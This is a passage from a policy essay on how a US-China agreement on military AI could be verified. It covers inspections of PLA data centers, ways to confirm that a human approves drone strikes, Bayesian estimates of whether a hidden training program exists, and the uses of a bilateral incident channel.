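A government that was obeying the agreement might still refuse inspections. An adversary could use a list of the PLA's data centers to choose targets. Inspectors who counted the chips would learn how much computing the army could use in a war, and they might see other sensitive things during their visits. The political scientists Coe and Vaynman, cited in *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026), argue that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can threaten a country's security.

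Article VII of the draft agreement is meant to reduce the risk by allowing more automated checks and less access for foreigners at sensitive sites. Scher and colleagues admit that other countries may consider this unfair. Foreigners would also have the least physical access to the sites likely to raise the most suspicion.

Past treaties offer some better ideas. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, inspectors watched the gates of a former missile factory and could weigh and sometimes X-ray large vehicles, but they could not enter the factory. Inspectors at the gate of a data center could likewise look for racks of chips going in. Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention may have to accept covers over sensitive equipment, and a PLA base could similarly cover everything except the chips and their cables.

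The two countries could also build a small computer that both trust. The PLA would rerun a sample of its declared work on it, and the inspectors would learn only whether the results matched. The host could take apart a few meters chosen at random from each batch to check that they were not listening devices. If the PLA rejected all of these methods for a particular site, the draft agreement would require it to switch off the chips there and let inspectors confirm that they stayed off. An army would strongly dislike shutting down its chips, but doing so would reveal very little to the inspectors.

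### Checking that a human decides

To check a limit on use, outsiders would have to watch how the PLA behaves. During an exercise, they could look for radio signals between a drone and its operator. If a drone attacked without a link, nobody could have approved that strike at the time, although an officer might have chosen the target before launch. The absence of a radio signal wouldn't prove that there was no link, because some drones trail a fiber-optic cable, which gives off no radio signal.

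The time between detecting a target and firing is another clue. If a battery fires half a second after its radar finds a target, no officer has considered the decision. If it fires after 20 seconds, an officer may have thought about it or may have pressed a button without looking. In either case, outsiders would be observing an exercise, and the PLA could change the settings in a war.

Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed in 2013 that armies keep sealed records of each attack, including what the operator saw and did. The army would give an international body only a hash, a short code that anyone can calculate from the file and that changes if the file is altered. After a disputed attack, the army could release the record, and the body could use the hash to check whether it was the original. This protects secrets well, but it can't prove that the army recorded every attack or that the operator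 understood what was on the screen. It would also be little help with Scott Bessent's version of the Shenzhen understanding, which covers only the start of a major operation.

### What a year without detection proves

By recent estimates, China could hide only a fairly small share of the world's chips. The AI Futures Project, an American forecasting group, has published Plan A, a scenario in which the United States and China control AI jointly. It estimates that a Chinese effort begun a year before the deal could hide 0.1 to 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing power without giving Washington unambiguous evidence, according to a passage quoted in the discussion of *Additional research for Plan A*. The estimate assumes that the United States enforces the deal competently.

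Scott Alexander, who contributed to the scenario, writes in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that investigators could locate 98.5 percent of existing chips, and that a project using the rest would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. That may satisfy someone worried about a race to superintelligence, but it is less reassuring for someone trying to enforce a cap. The scenario assumes about 200 million H100-equivalents in 2029, and 0.1 percent of them, or 200,000, could finish a run of 10^27 operations in under seven months.

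Suppose an American analyst thinks there is a 30 percent chance that the PLA has a secret training program. A year goes by and nobody finds one. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, shows how much this should change the analyst's mind. If *p* is the initial probability and *d* is the chance of finding a real program within a year, the new probability is:

*p*(1 − *d*) / [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)]

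Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 30 percent chance that the program exists, and a search finds nothing. If the search had an 80 percent chance of detecting an existing program, the probability that the program exists falls to 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.70), or about 8 percent. If the search had only a 10 percent chance, the probability falls to 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.70), or about 28 percent, so the analyst has learned almost nothing.

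| Initial probability of cheating | After a year, good detector | After a year, poor detector |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 9% |
| 30% | 8% | 28% |
| 50% | 17% | 47% |

The detection rates are only illustrations. The higher rate might be realistic for a large above-ground data center in a country that admits inspectors, but the lower rate probably overstates how often outsiders would detect violations of a rule about human approval.

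More years without a detection are reassuring only if each year brings a new chance of detection. With the poor detector, five such years would lower the analyst's estimate from 30 percent to 20 percent. But a cavern that hides a cluster from satellites this year will probably hide it next year too. If the good detector misses a fifth of programs because it can never detect them, the estimate should stay at about 8 percent however many years pass. A different kind of detector, such as a whistleblower program, would then help more than another year of satellite images. Programs can also go undetected for a long time by chance, as the Soviet case illustrates. A detector with a 10 percent chance each year would miss a program for 17 years about one time in six.

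The calculation also assumes no false alarms. Suppose the chance of cheating is 10 percent before any alarm, and the good detector raises a false alarm in 10 percent of years without cheating. After an alarm, the chance of a real violation would be only 47 percent. An alarm might then lead to a dispute like the one over the faint shocks near Lop Nur.

Outsiders also have to detect a violation early enough to respond. In Gan's model of a pause in AI development, the country that is behind would at first need 12 months to catch up with the paused leader. After two years it would need less than six, because its computing power would have kept growing. Both sides need more monitoring as the warning time shrinks, and after about 19 months the monitoring costs them more than the agreement is worth. Halving the cost of monitoring delays that point to about 32 months, while doubling it makes the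 agreement unworkable from the start.

These figures depend heavily on Gan's assumptions, and they include only the resources that monitoring uses, not the secrets it exposes. For a PLA data center, the secrets would probably matter more, so a deal that covered the PLA might have less time than Gan estimates.

### What the incident channel could add

The US-China incident channel of September 2026 could give the two governments a private place to ask each other questions, though it can't detect a secret program because each government reports its own incidents. The United States and the Soviet Union had a similar forum from 1972, the Standing Consultative Commission, which dealt with disputes over their missile agreements. In the 1970s American officials complained there that the Soviets were using an air-defense radar during missile tests, possibly in breach of a treaty, and the activity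 soon stopped. An American official could use the incident channel to ask about an unexplained cooling plant at a PLA base before anyone made a public accusation.

The channel could also test China's honesty. If American intelligence already knew that a PLA drone had fired without approval, Washington could wait to see whether Beijing reported it. A prompt report of an embarrassing military accident would be better evidence than a speech about human control. But without an agreed definition of an incident, Beijing may decide that the channel doesn't cover the PLA.
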